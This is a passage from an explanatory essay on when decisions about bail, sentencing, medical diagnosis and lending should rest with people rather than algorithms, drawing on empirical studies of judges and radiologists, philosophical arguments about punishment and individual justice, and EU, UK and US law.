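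Angelova and colleagues also studied how judges treated unrelated defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested, while on pretrial release, for a homicide or another very serious violent crime. Usually a different judge had released that person. Release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts and were back to normal by the fourth. Nearly all of the drop was among non-white defendants, whose release rate fell by 10 points, while the 0.7-point fall for white defendants was not statistically significant.

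The extra detentions were mainly of people the algorithm recommended releasing, and the misconduct rate didn't detectably change. The weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the contrast is suggestive at best. The researchers interpret the fall as an overreaction to a vivid event, but fear of being blamed for the next one could produce the same pattern.

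Letting the good judges override the score and making the others follow it would require knowing which judges are good. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise, but the researchers say their estimates for single judges are generally too imprecise to rely on, even with three and a half years of data. Their "better" group is also loosely defined, since it includes anyone with more than a 10 percent chance of beating the algorithm.

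They suggest adding the useful facts to the algorithm, teaching judges which facts to ignore, and giving judges regular feedback on the people they released. That seems more practical than a league table, although they didn't test any of these suggestions.

### Radiologists with an AI that beats most of them

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how well radiologists, an AI and the two together read chest X-rays. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's estimates added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The AI had learned from 224,316 X-rays and couldn't see the clinical history. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays under all four conditions, at least two weeks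 apart so that they would forget their earlier answers.

The researchers measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AI alone reached 0.85, better than 78 percent of the radiologists. A statistically ideal combination of the AI and the radiologist would have reached 0.88.

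The real combination fell far short of that. Seeing the AI's estimates moved radiologists closer to the AI but didn't make them more accurate on average, and it slowed them by about 4 percent. Seeing the clinical history, however, cut their average error by 4 percent. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they couldn't combine it properly with the AI's estimates.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when they saw an AI estimate that put the chance of disease near zero, and less accurate when the estimate was in the uncertain middle range. Seeing the AI's estimate also made radiologists less accurate when they were already confident that nothing was there, a judgment that was right more often than not.

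A reader who handles evidence correctly should never lose accuracy on average from more information, so something must have gone wrong in the updating. Agarwal and colleagues describe it with a formula in odds, where a 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25:

new odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^b × (her own odds)^d

A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only the AI evidence she didn't already have. In the best-fitting model, b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and radiologists treat the AI's evidence as if it were entirely separate from their own.

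Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20 percent, and the AI's evidence has a strength of 4. If that evidence is all new to her, the correct odds are 4 × 0.25 = 1, or a 50 percent chance. If the AI has only picked up the same faint shadow she noticed, it adds nothing and she should stay at 20 percent. With b at 0.26 and d set to 1 for simplicity, she ends up at about 26 percent in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

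In the researchers' model, someone whose only mistake is underweighting the AI always gains from it, just less than she could. The harm comes from double-counting evidence that she and the AI share. On average, these radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which is nearly the reverse of the automation bias in the small studies in Sánchez's review, where readers followed bad suggestions too readily. Individual radiologists varied a lot, and 48 percent of them improved with the AI.

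Fear of liability is another possible explanation, since it might make radiologists willing to raise an estimate but not to lower one. The researchers found that radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI's was near zero, which doesn't fit that pattern. Liability could still have an effect in a real hospital, because the study used old cases over which no patient could sue.

### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

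Agarwal and colleagues then asked whether each X-ray should go to the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI, depending on the AI's estimate. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed finding. For one condition, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should handle almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is very expensive, radiologists should take part in about 51 percent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate.

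The results support hiding the AI's estimate from the radiologist who gets the difficult cases. She adds little when the estimate is near zero. When it is in the middle, she does better than the AI, but seeing its estimate makes her do worse. The MASAI breast-screening trial also used a score to divide up radiologists' work, though it kept at least one radiologist on every examination.

Hospitals shouldn't copy this division directly. The benchmark was the pooled opinion of five specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test, so "accurate" here means agreeing with experts. The analysis handles one condition at a time, while a real X-ray can show several. Radiologists might also read differently once they know the AI has sent them only the uncertain cases. Training might fix the mistakes radiologists make when combining the evidence. Without those mistakes, the best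 plan would have sent many more cases to the radiologist and the AI together.

The results also come from an image classifier that outputs probabilities, and Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether the results apply to generative AI. A language model that outputs a written explanation could make it easier for doctors to notice when it relies on the same evidence they do, or it could make that evidence sound like a second opinion. A hospital that wants its doctors to use a language model should run the three-way comparison with that model and those doctors.

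### How Danish doctors weigh an AI against a familiar test

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, tested whether doctors misuse AI predictions in particular or all test results alike. They recruited 372 Danish primary care doctors. Each doctor read six descriptions of hypothetical patients with a suspected urinary tract infection, estimated the chance of infection, and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics. The doctors then saw one more piece of evidence and answered again. Some doctors, chosen at random, were told that this evidence was a urine dipstick result, and the rest were told that it was an AI's prediction with the same stated accuracy.

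Doctors adjusted their estimates 41 percent less in response to the AI than to the dipstick. About a third of them mostly ignored the AI. Those doctors practised and prescribed much like the others, but their clinics used less technology in general.

The doctors also misjudged how informative the AI's results were. The AI and the dipstick each detected 80 percent of infections and correctly cleared 60 percent of uninfected patients. A negative result is therefore more informative than a positive one. If a patient has a 50 percent chance of infection before the test, a positive result should raise it to 67 percent and a negative one should lower it to 25 percent. Doctors allowed for this difference with the dipstick. With the AI, they responded about correctly to positive results but not enough to negative ones, so they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative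 dipstick.

A doctor who assumes that the AI's prediction uses the same patient history she has read would be right to discount it somewhat. But in one part of the experiment, Huang and colleagues also told doctors that the prediction already included the dipstick result. When these doctors saw both, they updated almost exactly as much as if the two had been independent, which is the same double counting that the radiologists did in a different country and with a different disease.

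The patients were hypothetical, so the study couldn't measure whether the doctors or the AI would have been right more often. But it does show that professionals who are told how accurate a tool is may still not use it accordingly.

### Testing overrides in lending and elsewhere

Evidence from other fields is mostly consistent with the bail study. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. They also cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which differences between patients didn't justify most of the doctors' departures from treatment guidelines. But another study found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

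The same method would work for loan officers if the bank assigned applications to them roughly at random. Suppose an officer approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 42 of them default, while the 700 applicants with the best scores would have produced 35 defaults. If the bank earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $9,000 on each default, her judgment cost the bank $70,000 compared with following the score.

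Selective labels can distort this comparison too. If the bank looks only at the loans it made, an officer who turns away many good borrowers can have an excellent repayment record.

### Which results favour which arrangement

A person can improve on a good algorithm only if she knows something relevant that the algorithm doesn't and recognises the cases where it matters. The radiologists met the first condition, since the clinical history helped them, but on average they failed the second. Most of the bail judges did worse because they used the extra facts they had. The best judges seem to have met both conditions.

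If people do worse with the tool than without it, and the tool alone is no better than they are, accuracy is a reason to leave the tool out. This can be true of only some cases. Based on the chest X-ray results, for example, a hospital could show radiologists the AI's estimate when it is near zero and hide it when it is in the middle of the range.

The accuracy case for placing AI under human judgment is strongest when the person and the algorithm together beat either one alone. The institution has to show this with its own staff, because results could differ with another group of judges or radiologists. The possible gain may also be small. For the chest X-rays, even an ideal combination would have raised the AUC only from 0.85 to 0.88.

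When the algorithm alone does best, the most accurate approach is to rely on it and limit overrides to facts with proven value. The evidence suggests this is the case for bail, provided recorded misconduct is an acceptable measure of what the court cares about. If nine in ten judges add more mistakes than they remove, a court can't justify keeping them in charge by saying they catch the algorithm's mistakes. It would need another reason, such as the defendant's claim that a person should answer for the decision to jail him.

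## Decide whether the judgment must be a person's, however accurate the algorithm

Some people would object to a computer sentencing a burglar even if it made fewer mistakes than any judge. We can test whether they have a good reason by assuming that the algorithm is as accurate as the best human available and seeing which objections still hold. Those that do are reasons to keep the algorithm out of the decision, or to place it under human judgment, however accurate it is.

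*Justice by Algorithm*, a 2023 paper in *Criminal Justice Ethics*, compares two imaginary judges. Judge Judy weighs everything relevant to the punishment and chooses the sentence herself. Judge Joe always imposes the sentence that a program called ProTRACTOR recommends, without using his own judgment. The program is exactly as good as Judy at finding the right sentence, so defendants in Joe's court do no worse on average. The paper asks whether his court still lacks something important.

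No existing tool comes close to ProTRACTOR. COMPAS estimates the risk of reoffending, but a program that matched Judy would also have to weigh motive, planning and the harm done, and how these interact. Joe's case is more realistic, because a hurried judge with a recommendation in front of her could end up working much as he does.

### Punishment as condemnation

A parking fine and a prison sentence both cost the offender something, but only prison carries a stigma. The philosopher Joel Feinberg used this contrast to argue that punishment expresses a community's disapproval. *Justice by Algorithm* builds on his view, roughly as follows:

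1. A sentence should express how strongly the community condemns the crime, partly because this shows victims that the community takes their rights seriously.
2. A sentence does this only if someone with standing to speak for the community judged how severe it should be, and the public can see the result.
3. Joe chose to rely on ProTRACTOR, but he has no view of how bad any particular crime was.
4. Joe's sentences therefore condemn nobody, even when they are the right length.

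Critics of Feinberg reply that a court can condemn a crime with a public statement, without locking anyone up. The paper's argument is compatible with this, because it relies only on what the sentencing process expresses and leaves other theories to justify prison. But the criticism suggests a defense of Joe, who could denounce the burglary in a speech and let ProTRACTOR pick the number of years. However, the number is part of the message. In Robert Nozick's phrase, punishment tells the offender "this is how wrong what you did was". If Joe calls two burglaries equally bad and the program gives one burglar twice as long, his speech and his sentence contradict each other.

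A better objection is that somebody other than Joe may have done the condemning. Suppose a public agency designed ProTRACTOR to double the sentence for burgling an occupied home. The agency has then made a judgment about that crime, much as a legislature does when it sets a minimum sentence. The paper accepts this, and in the end requires only "meaningful public control", which means that people acting for the political community, whether judges or the program's designers, must control sentencing decisions.

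A private company working without detailed public instructions doesn't qualify, which is a problem for commercial tools like COMPAS. An agency whose program worked out its own weights from past cases doesn't qualify either, unless the agency can explain how the program reaches its results. Even careful public designers can only condemn types of crime, because they know nothing about the particular burglar being sentenced. A judge therefore still has a role, though a smaller one than the example of Joe first suggests.

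The argument also assumes that the state has the standing to condemn. The philosopher Tommie Shelby doubts this when the state is complicit in the crimes it punishes. *Justice by Algorithm* replies that public officials should still keep control, because their control makes the state's hypocrisy easier to see.

Condemnation matters only in punishment. A judge setting bail has no crime to condemn yet, because the defendant hasn't been convicted. Doctors don't condemn patients by diagnosing them, nor do banks condemn applicants by turning down loans, so this argument can't justify keeping AI out of hospitals or banks.

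### Judging the person or the group

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can serve individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without generalizing from earlier ones. A risk score is a generalization from earlier cases. If police rearrested 60 of every 100 past defendants who shared a man's recorded features, the score puts his risk at 60 percent, although he did none of what those 60 people did. If he has a right to individual justice, and only a person can provide it, then the score can't settle his case, however accurate it is. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly argues that predictive algorithms in court conflict with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

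People generalize too. A judge who thinks that young men with drug habits skip court is judging by group, without ever having had to write down the groups she uses. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that a program can receive evidence about the particular person and a judge can rely on statistics, so the contrast between them is less sharp than it looks.

Huq also thinks the purpose of the evidence matters. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen 90 percent of the time. Its owner, in another room, can be 90 percent confident that it is blue now. A friend who sees the blue screen has better evidence in one respect, because she would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour. Courts have a reason to want evidence like the friend's when they decide whether someone committed a crime. If they convicted people for resembling criminals, obeying the law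 would protect nobody, and the threat of punishment would stop deterring crime. But a bail judge has to predict what someone will do, and Huq sees no obvious objection to using statistics for that.

Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, has the best answer to this. She agrees that courts may use statistics, and interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a claim to a fair share of the law's burdens and benefits. She argues that other people's crimes don't justify extra burdens on a defendant. A court may count a fact against him only if he could deliberately control it and could know that it counts. If using that fact still puts some unavoidable extra burden on him, he must get a benefit that outweighs the burden.

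By this standard, the 21-year-old shoplifting suspect from the first section has a complaint, because two of the seven points behind his new-arrest score were for being under 23. He could control whether he turned up for his court dates, but not his age. Schooling, family background and neighbourhood fail the standard for the same reason. Jorgensen concludes that her conditions rule out the most common uses of algorithms in bail decisions.

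Jorgensen's conditions also rule out many human decisions. A judge who jails someone for being 21 treats him just as unfairly as an algorithm would, and she criticizes cash bail because it burdens the very poor most, whether or not an algorithm is involved. Her conditions limit which facts anyone may use, so they aren't really an argument for having a human decide.

She also argues that before an official deliberately harms someone, the evidence should be solid enough that one new fact is unlikely to overturn it. A score alone is rarely that solid. For example, a defendant's 60 percent risk of missing court might fall sharply once somebody learns that he missed his last hearing because he was in hospital. This argument does favour having a person who looks for such facts.

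The argument is stronger in sentencing. Sabera's *Beyond “Fairness”* builds on Jorgensen's work to argue that punishing people based on predictions conflicts with negative retributivism, the view that courts may punish only the guilty and never more than they deserve. If a burglar gets two extra years because of a high risk score, he is serving them for crimes he hasn't committed.

In medicine, comparing a patient with other people usually helps the patient, because what a doctor knows about pneumonia comes from other patients. Such comparisons are harder to accept in lending. If a bank refuses 100 applicants who each have a 15 percent risk of default, it turns away about 85 who would have repaid, and each of them could complain of being refused because of what other borrowers did. But a loan officer with the same application would also have to guess from past borrowers, so giving her the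 decision wouldn't remove the complaint.

### Reasons that people can challenge

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its records show an unpaid debt that she cleared two years ago. She can send the receipt if the bank gives her this reason, but if it tells her only that she scored 580 and needed 600, she won't know what to dispute.

The general argument against institutions using opaque models for high-stakes decisions is that people should be able to challenge decisions that seriously harm them. To do that, they need to know what the decision was based on, and an opaque model can't show them. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) defends the first premise. It proposes an individual right, modelled on due process, to contest AI decisions, and uses loans as one example.

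The conclusion excludes only some algorithms. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow from the inputs to the result. She opposed the common practice of using a second program to explain a model nobody can follow, because the explanation may not match what the model does. The PSA meets Rudin's standard, since anyone with the table can recalculate a score.

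Using a readable model to predict crime seems to lose little or no accuracy. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods. They suggest this may be because machine learning gains most from audio, video and text, while a court's tool usually gets a short list of facts such as age and criminal history.

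Jorgensen gives the example of COMPAS, which draws on up to 137 facts about a person and is correct about 68 percent of the time when it predicts rearrest within two years. A standard formula that uses seven facts does about as well, and so does a rule that uses only date of birth and the number of earlier convictions.

Mammograms are probably different. Complex models do best on data such as images, so a screening programme that replaced Transpara with a readable model might miss more cancers. In lending, whether a complex model is more accurate may depend on the data. A short application form resembles a court file, but years of bank transactions may contain more patterns that a complex model can use. A lender should build both kinds and compare them on its own borrowers before claiming that it needs the opaque one.

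Lenders may also fear that applicants who know the formula will game it. Jorgensen argues that gaming is a problem only if people can easily change an input without changing what it is meant to measure. An applicant who pays off a credit card to raise her score has also become a safer borrower. If the model gave points for applying in the morning, applicants could raise their scores without becoming safer borrowers, and the bank should question its use of the time of day.

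A more troubling objection is that the reasons people give may not be their real ones. *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* (Pruss, 2021) describes an experiment in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges fictitious cases, varying how strongly the case law supported the defendant and whether he had likeable personal characteristics. These legally irrelevant characteristics predicted the judges' decisions better than the case law did, but the judges' written reasons mentioned only legal principles.

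So a written judgment isn't a reliable record of what caused the decision. It is still worth having because it commits the judge to grounds that an appeal court can examine and reject. An interpretable model has the advantage that its stated points produce the score, but somebody still has to explain why being under 23 should count against a defendant.

Reasons are most valuable to people who can act on them. A loan applicant can correct her file, pay off a debt or try another lender, and a convicted defendant can appeal. Disputing a diagnosis doesn't change whether a patient has cancer. She can ask for a biopsy, and she might sensibly prefer an opaque program that finds more cancers to a transparent one that finds fewer. To take the biopsy, her doctor still needs to know which part of the image looks suspicious.

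### Someone who can answer for the decision

*Justice by Algorithm* rests its case for condemnation on a claim about responsibility that might apply more widely. If an official seriously harms someone, the person harmed should be able to ask "why did you do this to me?" and get an answer. An official can answer only for a decision that reflects her own judgment and values. On this view, nobody in Joe's courtroom can answer the burglar, because Joe can explain why he adopted ProTRACTOR but not why this burglar got four years. If the program had a racial bias that nobody could have detected in advance, Joe's sentences would be biased even if he wasn't.

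The paper separates blame for a sentence from authorship of it. A sentence is Joe's own only if he judged the case, whether or not anyone can blame him for it. It is natural to blame Joe, since he chose the program and could have ignored it, and he may well deserve blame if he knew the program was unreliable. The paper concedes that people's intuitions about blame differ when the program is generally reliable. Its argument doesn't depend on settling that question, because the burglar wasn't asking for someone to punish after a mistake.

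An institution could answer for some decisions in place of an individual. In the debate over autonomous weapons, some people accept that programmers and regulators can exercise the necessary control while they develop the system. A hospital could similarly take responsibility for choosing a cancer test, publishing its error rates and compensating the patients it fails. Doctors already rely on blood tests that they couldn't run themselves, and most patients still feel that someone is responsible for the result. A bank could do much the same, as long as some employee has the power to correct a record and reverse a refusal. An institutional answer isn't enough in sentencing, because showing that a program matches the best judges doesn't explain why a particular man deserves four years.

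Having a person sign the decision doesn't solve this either. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan for a generative AI tool to help decide disputes over unemployment benefits. The tool would produce an analysis and a recommended ruling from hearing transcripts and documents, and a human referee would sign the ruling if she agreed. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

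A referee can probably check in five minutes that the algorithm's analysis looks sensible. But if a claimant asks why she didn't believe his account of how he lost his job, she may have no answer of her own. In that case, the algorithm may be subordinate to her judgment in name only.

### Whether a score changes what sentencing is about

Pruss argues that a risk tool can distort sentencing even with a judge in charge, because it affects what people think a sentence is for. The risk tool COMPAS uses information about education, family relationships and economic circumstances. None of these makes a burglary worse, so they are relevant only if the sentence is meant to prevent future crime. A court that adopts the tool has therefore taken a side in an old moral dispute about punishment, perhaps without noticing. If Pruss is right, a judge will find it harder to separate what a burglar deserves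 from what he might do next.

Pruss also argues that risk tools presuppose legal formalism, the view that a law has one correct meaning that judges can find and apply mechanically. This argument seems less convincing, because estimating someone's chance of rearrest doesn't involve interpreting any law. The criticism better fits ProTRACTOR, which recommends the sentence itself.

She considers the objection that sentencing was mechanical long before anyone used COMPAS. A 1984 law led to federal guidelines with a 258-box table for setting sentences. She replies, in part, that the commission that wrote them allowed criminal history but excluded traits such as age and race, which have little moral significance even when they predict reoffending. The table restricted judges without making prediction the purpose of the sentence.

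Pruss acknowledges that judges could consider the risk of reoffending before these tools existed, so a score may only make explicit what they were already doing. She also says that nobody yet knows how strong the distortion is in practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, which counts against a large distortion. A smaller distortion could still show up in how judges explain their sentences.

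### The case against a right to a human decision

Huq considers several justifications for a right to a human decision and thinks none supports a general right. He is writing about decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as bail and welfare claims, but not most trials.

He doubts that people always feel more respected when a human judges them than when an algorithm does. In a crowded court, a powerful stranger may air a defendant's failings in public, rank him within minutes, and simply dislike him. An algorithm's impersonal result could be less humiliating.

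Human judgment can also bring inconsistency and prejudice. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Huq cites research that found differences between judges then doubled, so a defendant could get six more months just for being assigned a harsh judge. Some studies also found that racial gaps widened. Huq cites other research in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them.

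The best example on the other side is the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, which the data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor when she applied for federal housing assistance. The mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq replies that a right to human review would also attract people whose claims the system had correctly refused. He calls them Elizabeth Taylors. Suppose 20 Catherines and 80 Elizabeths appeal. If the reviewer believes 18 of the Catherines but 20 of the Elizabeths fool her, she corrects 18 mistakes and makes 20 new ones, and some of the housing goes to people who don't qualify. Huq also expects wealth and education to influence who appeals. He would rather put the money into testing and improving the system, and proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". (A score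 is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 percent of the people it puts at 20 percent risk go on to have the outcome.)

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* presents Huq's position as a demand for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right to a human decision has failed, whether its purpose is accuracy or dignity, but wants other legal mechanisms that strengthen human agency.

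Huq's reply works best against appeals that ask a reviewer to weigh the whole case again. Taylor needed a simpler review, in which someone could check the record against documents, correct it and run the program again without substituting their own opinion. If documents cut the number of successful Elizabeths from 20 to 2, the same reviewer corrects 18 mistakes and makes only 2. Better auditing would help future applicants, but it wouldn't have got Taylor her housing.

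Insisting on a human can do serious harm when the tool is better. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the people who took over choosing where to dig had a far lower hit rate. Suppose, similarly, that an AI misses 8 of every 100 cancers and a radiologist misses 12, with the same number of false alarms. If a hospital keeps the radiologist in charge because it believes patients deserve a human, four more women go undiagnosed for every 100 with cancer. Those women would have a much stronger complaint than a patient who wanted a human reader for its own sake.

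In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that flaws in human judgment don't by themselves justify using machines. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. It's hard to see what those would be in cancer detection, but they are central to sentencing. Huq partly agrees, accepting that someone might have a legitimate complaint if an algorithm settled a moral question, and that machines may be a poor fit if a decision's main purpose is to allocate blame.

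### When the judgment should stay with a person

A court should not let a program like ProTRACTOR decide how much punishment an offence deserves, even if the program is as good as the best judge. Legislatures and public commissions can set ranges, but a person who has considered the particular crime should choose the sentence and explain it. A risk score could still inform any part of the sentence meant to protect the public.

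Bail is harder because a person should have to justify jailing someone who may be innocent, but most judges seem to make less accurate decisions when they override the risk score. A court can respect both concerns by having the judge look for mistakes and missing facts, and explain any detention in her own words. Letting her jail a low-risk defendant because he has no telephone is much harder to defend.

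In diagnosis, none of these arguments justifies excluding a more accurate program. A hospital could still offer a human reading to patients who want one, as long as it tells them how many more cancers the human is likely to miss. The choice of treatment should stay with the patient and her doctor, because it depends on what she is willing to risk.

A lender should not use an opaque model if a readable one predicts default about as well. If the opaque model is clearly more accurate, it may approve good borrowers whom the readable one would refuse. The lender has to weigh that benefit against leaving applicants unable to find out what went wrong. At a minimum, the lender should be able to give each refused applicant a specific and true reason, and have an employee who can fix the record and change the result.

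## Check what the law forbids and what it requires of the human

A lender in the United States must give specific reasons when it refuses someone credit, and European data protection law often lets people ask for a human to review a computer's refusal. Rules of this kind either ban a use of AI, forbid decisions by a machine alone, require reasons, or require a human overseer who is capable of doing the job. An institution needs to know which kind it faces, because a bank can comply fully with a rule about reasons without having a person review any applications.

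### Uses that the law bans

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a short list of uses. One, in Article 5(1)(d), is using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of the person's traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how they will behave. The Act's examples of traits include nationality, place of birth, level of debt and type of car.

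The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* place a risk score at a bail hearing outside this ban. In their example, a judge deciding whether to detain a person accused of a serious crime uses a tool trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases, along with facts such as age group, income and employment. The ban has an exception for AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that objective and verifiable facts already support that assessment. The guidelines treat the judge's decision as an assessment of this kind.

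That reading is generous to courts. The file may show that a man took part in last month's burglary, but that evidence may reveal little about whether he will commit another, which is what the score predicts. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines aren't binding, so a court could still read the exception more narrowly.

The ban matters more for the police. Under the guidelines, a system that predicts terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status is presumably illegal. A tool that rates a child as a future offender because a sibling or friend has a high score is probably illegal too. A police force can't escape the ban by adding a token fact, because anything else that goes into the prediction has to be "real, substantial and meaningful".

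Ordinary credit scoring falls outside this ban because a bank that profiles customers to protect its own finances isn't trying to predict a crime. A separate ban on social scoring could still apply to a lender. The guidelines give the example of a credit agency using unrelated personal characteristics to decide whether someone should get a housing loan. They also note that EU consumer credit law forbids lenders to take information from social networks when assessing an applicant.

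In the Netherlands, a tool called OxRec was faulted for other reasons. It predicts reoffending, and the probation service used it about 44,000 times a year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broke privacy law. The justice ministry told the service to adjust OxRec or stop using it. The Commission's guidelines had cited OxRec as an example of how crime prediction can help law enforcement. The AI Act's own bans took effect on 2 February 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no regulator had announced any enforcement of them.

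In the United States, the best-known limits on risk scores in sentencing come from *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score because its formula was secret, that using it meant judging him as a member of a group, and that it wrongly factored in his sex. The state's Supreme Court rejected all three arguments but restricted how judges may use COMPAS scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, but they may use it to help decide whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, as long as it isn't the determining factor. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

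Any report that gives a judge a COMPAS score must include written warnings, including that the company keeps the formula secret and that, according to some studies, the tool may rate too many minority offenders as high risk. The warnings don't include guidance on how far a judge should discount a particular score.

The court's distinction is also hard to apply. A judge who concludes from the score that a burglar can't live safely under supervision will probably send him to prison. The ruling allows this if she has other reasons, and most case files contain some. She can cite his earlier convictions, for example, even if they wouldn't have led her to the same sentence without the score.

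### Decisions by a machine alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

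The rules for health data are stricter. To let an AI clear mammograms without a radiologist, a hospital would probably need each patient's explicit consent or a law that permits it in the public interest. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for criminal courts.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organization can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "refuse" whenever the computer recommends it. The human's part must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, closed a different loophole.

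SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase the data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the lending decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether Article 22 applied to the score.

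The CJEU held that it did, in three steps:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
2. SCHUFA calculated that probability automatically.
3. The result affected people significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

So if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself the automated decision, and it is illegal unless one of the exceptions applies. The first step is the most debatable, because SCHUFA itself hadn't refused anyone credit. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, also found this step less clear than the others. But the CJEU saw that the opposite answer would leave OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation. The bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain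 it because it hadn't made the decision.

Suppose 100 of a bank's applicants have low scores from an agency. If loan officers refuse 97 of them, the bank is drawing strongly on the score. If they look at payslips and rent records and approve 40, the score is probably just one piece of evidence. The CJEU set no figure, so a bank whose officers refuse 80 can't be sure whether it is drawing strongly on the score.

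Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks whose staff took part in the decisions but followed the score nearly every time. How often staff depart from the score is a better test than most, but it's imperfect, because officers who refuse 97 of 100 people may have examined every file and agreed with the score each time. It's also uncertain how the CJEU's reasoning applies to a bank that calculates its own scores, since the court was worried about a gap between two companies.

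The Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a firm could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states dropped the attempt to weaken the article. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament would start only once Parliament had agreed its own position, the Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The package was still a proposal on 10 November, when the law firm Lewis Silkin summarised it in *Digital Rulebook* (2026), so the existing Article 22 still applied.

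The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act sets no threshold for meaningful involvement, but it lets ministers specify cases that do or don't count.

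The Act also relaxes the general prohibition. A British lender can now usually use a machine alone to refuse loans if it tells applicants about the decision, lets them respond and contest it, and provides human intervention. The tighter restrictions still apply to sensitive data such as health records, so a hospital has much less freedom than a bank.

American states have concentrated on health insurers. A California law from 2024 forbids insurers to let AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other competent health professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history. An Arizona law from 2025 requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and use independent medical judgment. Texas went further the same year and barred the firms that review claims from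 using automated systems, even in part, to decide on a denial.

These laws are aimed at refusals. An insurer in California can let software approve a scan, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can harm the patient's health. Texas comes close to excluding AI from denials, while California and Arizona place it under a clinician's judgment. In September 2026, California also passed a law on firing workers by AI alone. Any such rule has to establish how much a manager must do for the decision to count as her own.

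### Reasons for a refusal

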